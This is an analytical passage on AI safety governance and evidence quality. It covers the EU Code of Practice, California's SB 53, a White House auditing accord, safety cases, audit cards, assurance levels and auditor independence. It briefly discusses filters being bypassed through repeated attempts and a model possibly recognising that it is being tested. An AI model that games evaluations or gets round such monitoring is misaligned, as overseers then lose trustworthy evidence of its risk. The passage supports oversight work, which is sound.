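Five samples are enough to show what a test is like, but too few to reliably find occasional mistakes. If a tenth of the answers were wrongly graded, five random samples would include a wrongly graded answer only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

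The Code also gives outside evaluators more freedom than the companies' own frameworks do. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

Outside evaluators must normally assess the model before release too. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions: when a company can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, and when the model is about as safe as one already assessed. The second exception could have let risk rise gradually, with each model slightly riskier than the last. The Code limits this by requiring that the older model either went through a full assessment itself or was on the market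 before the Code came out.

#### Where the EU's standard is weak

Companies still choose their own thresholds. They must define measurable levels of risk and explain why these keep the overall risk acceptable, but the Code sets no maximum level of risk. A company's estimate can also be a single word such as "moderate", which leaves readers with the same problem as Anthropic's "low".

"State of the art" is a demanding standard only where good methods exist. A company could use the best available method for estimating the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic and still have very weak evidence. The signatories accept the precautionary principle for such cases, but the Code doesn't specify how much caution a given amount of uncertainty requires.

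A company could follow the Code and still score poorly on AGREE II's questions about the search for evidence. It can choose among methods such as literature reviews, forecasts and public consultation, and it doesn't have to describe its search in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The Code covers updates better, because a company must explain how and why it changed its framework each time.

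The AI Office sees far more of this evidence than the public, who may get only a summary. A company can demonstrate reproducibility by giving its data and code to the AI Office in confidence. Confidentiality is sensible for dangerous biology tests, but the auditors who found many unverifiable claims in public reports might find just as many under the Code.

A lot therefore depends on whether the AI Office can check what it receives. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's computing-power threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

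The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing them a year later by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's rule against false statements

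California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) quotes the governor's office describing it as the country's first law on frontier AI safety.

Its main requirements apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems and govern themselves, and must review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new model, although an ordinary system card can count. They can redact either document to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons.

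The law works more like the RIGHT checklist than like GRADE, because it requires a company to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk but doesn't require the assessment to be sound. A company that said it asks its staff whether they are worried would have described a method, and one that is easy to follow. The law also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so ambitious frameworks carry more legal risk than modest ones.

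The rule on false statements could do more to improve the quality of evidence. Companies can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and large developers can't make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. However, according to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

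Suppose a company writes that its model is very unlikely to help a novice make a weapon. The statement would probably break the law if the company's own tests had shown the opposite. The company would have a much better defence if it had run one weak test and honestly found the result reassuring. Most claims that auditors criticise are of this second kind, unsupported but not known to be false.

A court would have to decide how much testing makes a company's statement about risk reasonable, and its answer could become California's standard of evidence. In the meantime, companies can reduce their legal exposure by being vague, because a claim that a risk is "low" is harder to disprove than a claim that it is below 1%.

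The fines are small for companies of this size. The same amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the EU's rules, as much as California's maximum for 600 violations. However, a public lawsuit by California's Attorney General might hurt the company more than the fine.

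SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included them, along with a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, and that lawmakers dropped both.

As of early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit under the EU's rules or SB 53 seems to have become public. Both are in force, but it is still unclear how strictly regulators will interpret words like "appropriate" and "reasonable".

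### Auditors without a standard

President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. Each company monitors its models with internal controls, an internal team checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members oversees the other three layers.

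In early December the White House announced dates for these commitments. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies are SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
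| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

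Neither the accord nor the timetable states what standard the auditors should apply. The only standards mentioned are the companies' own, which aren't due until a month after the auditors are hired. An auditor who starts on time may have nothing to audit against for several weeks, and will then check a company against rules the company wrote.

The auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. In December the White House said the internal team and the auditor were there "to monitor model safety", a much bigger task. An auditor could truthfully report that every filter works as designed, even if the design is too weak to stop a determined attacker.

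Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessment firm might help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review. Desai runs a business that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter requirements, but AGREE II covers the same concerns under editorial independence.

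The auditors could borrow from the EU Code, since several of the six companies already have to meet it. Researchers have also proposed more specific methods, each for a different part of the problem.

| Proposal | Question from AGREE II or GRADE that it helps to answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Validity-centred evaluation | Is the evidence direct? (GRADE) | Studies of whether test scores predict real outcomes |
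| Safety cases | Does each conclusion link to evidence? (AGREE II, item 12) | Experts' time, repeated for each major change to a model |
| Audit cards | Were the reviewers qualified and independent? (AGREE II, items 13, 22 and 23) | A few pages of extra reporting |
| Assurance levels | How thorough was the outside review? (AGREE II, item 13) | Months of work and access to company secrets |

### Checking that the test matches the claim

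A good test can still be the wrong one for the claim it is meant to support. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

The first step is to decide whether the claim is about a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, or a *construct*, which they can't. "This model adds numbers correctly" is about a criterion, and an addition test would support it. "This model reasons like a graduate student" is about a construct. Companies have supported such claims with scores on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A high score shows that the model can answer those questions, but the company needs further evidence that this amounts to reasoning.

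The research behind the brief covers five kinds of validity. Here is how they might apply to a company that uses a multiple-choice biology test to argue that its model can't help novices make weapons:

| Kind of validity | What an auditor could ask |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the skills an attacker would need? |
| Criterion | Do models with higher scores give people more help in a laboratory? |
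| Construct | Does the score reflect knowledge of biology, or did something else affect it, such as the model recognising a test? |
| External | Would the result be the same with other users, better tools or a longer conversation? |
| Consequential | What happens if the company relies on the score and is wrong? |

The brief is mostly about companies that exaggerate what their models can do. When making safety claims, companies are tempted to understate it instead, by treating a low score on a narrow test as proof that a model lacks a broad ability. The same three questions work in both cases, but an auditor has to remember which mistake would benefit the company.

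Answering these questions can be very expensive. Finding out whether a model's biology scores predict how much it helps people in practice, for example, would take several more laboratory trials like the one with novices. An auditor who required this kind of validation for every test would reject nearly all the existing evidence. It is more practical to let companies use a test whose validity is uncertain, provided that they claim no more than the evidence supports. The claim that a model scored below experts on a set of questions needs much less support than the claim that it is safe.

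### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power, offshore oil and military aviation have used safety cases for decades. They usually consist of a main claim, an argument for it, and evidence for each part of the argument.

Take a hypothetical company with a chatbot:

| Part | Example |
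|---|---|
| Claim | Novices are very unlikely to get help with biological weapons from the chatbot |
| Argument | They could get it only if the filter missed a dangerous request, and the filter rarely does |
| Evidence | In a test by outside experts, the filter missed 3 of 1,000 disguised requests |

This argument depends on the unstated assumption that people will try only once. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a person who makes 300 of them has a 59% chance of getting through at least once.

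The company could repair the argument by adding a claim that it suspends accounts after ten blocked requests, since ten attempts give only a 3% chance of success. It would then need evidence that the suspensions work and that people can't simply open new accounts. A reader who sees "99.7% blocked" in an ordinary model report might never think of these issues. The best reason to use safety cases is that writing out the argument makes the missing steps easier to find.

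Anthropic already does something similar with the numbered claims in its Risk Reports. The justification the EU Code requires could easily take this form, though the Code doesn't use the term.

#### Have safety cases made other industries safer?

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the *Piper Alpha* platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. No disaster on that scale has happened on a British platform since. But *Piper Alpha* was the only one before the requirement, and the government also gave the industry a new safety regulator around the same time. Under GRADE, a before-and-after comparison like this would be very weak evidence.

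The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before. In an official review published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and had left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and another 30% "unclassified". People had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

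Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove there weren't any. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a similar criticism in 2011, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. She also observed that most papers on safety cases contained opinions or advice on how to write one, but no data on whether safety cases work.

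Leveson prefers the approach of the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. The programme covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover from flooding. The Navy wants "objective quality evidence" of both, meaning facts that someone can verify by measurement or testing, and it conducts regular audits.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 20. GRADE's raters can give more credit to observational evidence when an effect is this large, although submarines also improved in other ways.

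SUBSAFE is a reason not to copy safety cases into AI without the measurements that would make them useful. Engineers know how strong a weld must be to survive at a given depth, but nobody knows what score on an alignment test would show that a model can be trusted. A safety case for AI is therefore likely to rest more on argument, which is where the Nimrod safety case went wrong.

Time is another problem, because the Nimrod safety case took about four years and AI companies often replace a model within months. They could reuse parts of an old case for a new model, but would have to check each assumption again. An auditor might get more for the money by paying a separate team to write the case *against* a release. If that team found a serious gap in a week, the company would learn more than from another hundred pages defending the release.

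### Audit cards

Outside testers also need to disclose how they work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include a short account of the evaluation's context. An audit card focuses more on who ran a test and the conditions they worked under than STREAM does, which covers the details of a biology or chemistry test.

To fill in a card, evaluators describe who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Throughout, they should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also say when their findings will expire, for instance if the company retrains the model.

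Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account.

| Topic | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How it was evaluated | 1.15 |
| Review of the work | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of evaluators | 0.15 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports scored 0 on the last topic, including all seven by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes). The three that scored above 0 were by developers. Readers most need to know who chose and paid the evaluators when a report is supposed to be independent, so outside evaluators should fix this first, by adding a paragraph to their reports.

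Developers were also inconsistent across their own reports. The overall averages for Google DeepMind's four reports ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that nobody had decided what a report should include.

Like AGREE II's ratings, these scores measure how well work is reported. A team that openly explained that nobody had reviewed its work could get full marks for review. Evaluators fill in their own cards, so they could lie, and companies may object to revealing some details. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive information and describing evaluators as a group to protect their privacy. A card makes it harder to call an audit independent when the auditor also designed the safeguards, though it can't make the audit independent.

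### Levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean that someone spent a week with the public version of a model or a year inside the company. Accountants have long distinguished between such levels of scrutiny. They give *reasonable assurance* that a company's accounts are fairly presented after a full audit, but *limited assurance* after a lighter review, which means only that they noticed nothing to suggest a serious problem.

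*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, applies this idea to AI with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check a company continuously, and their methods are strong enough to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. An auditor following this scheme would:

1. decide which of the company's claims to check, and against what standard;
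2. get access to the confidential information needed to check them;
3. examine the organisation as well as its models, since a good filter is little use if staff can switch it off;
4. report the conclusion along with the level of assurance behind it.

The last step resembles the way GRADE separates a result from its certainty. "No serious problems, level 1" and "no serious problems, level 4" are the same result, but a regulator could rely much more on the second. AGREE II gives credit for outside review but is much less able to distinguish between these levels.

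Higher audit levels require more time and access, which creates burdens and risks. With more time, auditors can design their own tests and repeat them, but company staff have to help and the model may be released later. Auditors who can inspect a model's internal workings learn more than those who can only send it prompts, but each extra person with that access makes a leak of the model more likely. Companies may also advertise a level-1 audit as though it were conclusive.

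#### Who pays the auditor?

The obvious worry is that companies will choose lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of having the audited company pay its auditor, and to alternatives. Unusually good evidence on this problem comes from another field.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, though the true levels were often well above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also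 paid auditors more for accuracy.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

This was a large randomised trial, so its main weakness as evidence about AI is indirectness. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again in an afternoon, whereas a second opinion on a model's goals might take weeks and still be disputed. Few auditors are qualified to test a frontier model, so there are fewer to choose from at random.

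Parts of the design would still apply to the six companies. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a sample of each audit. Under the White House timetable, each company instead hires its own auditor, which is closer to the system that failed in Gujarat.
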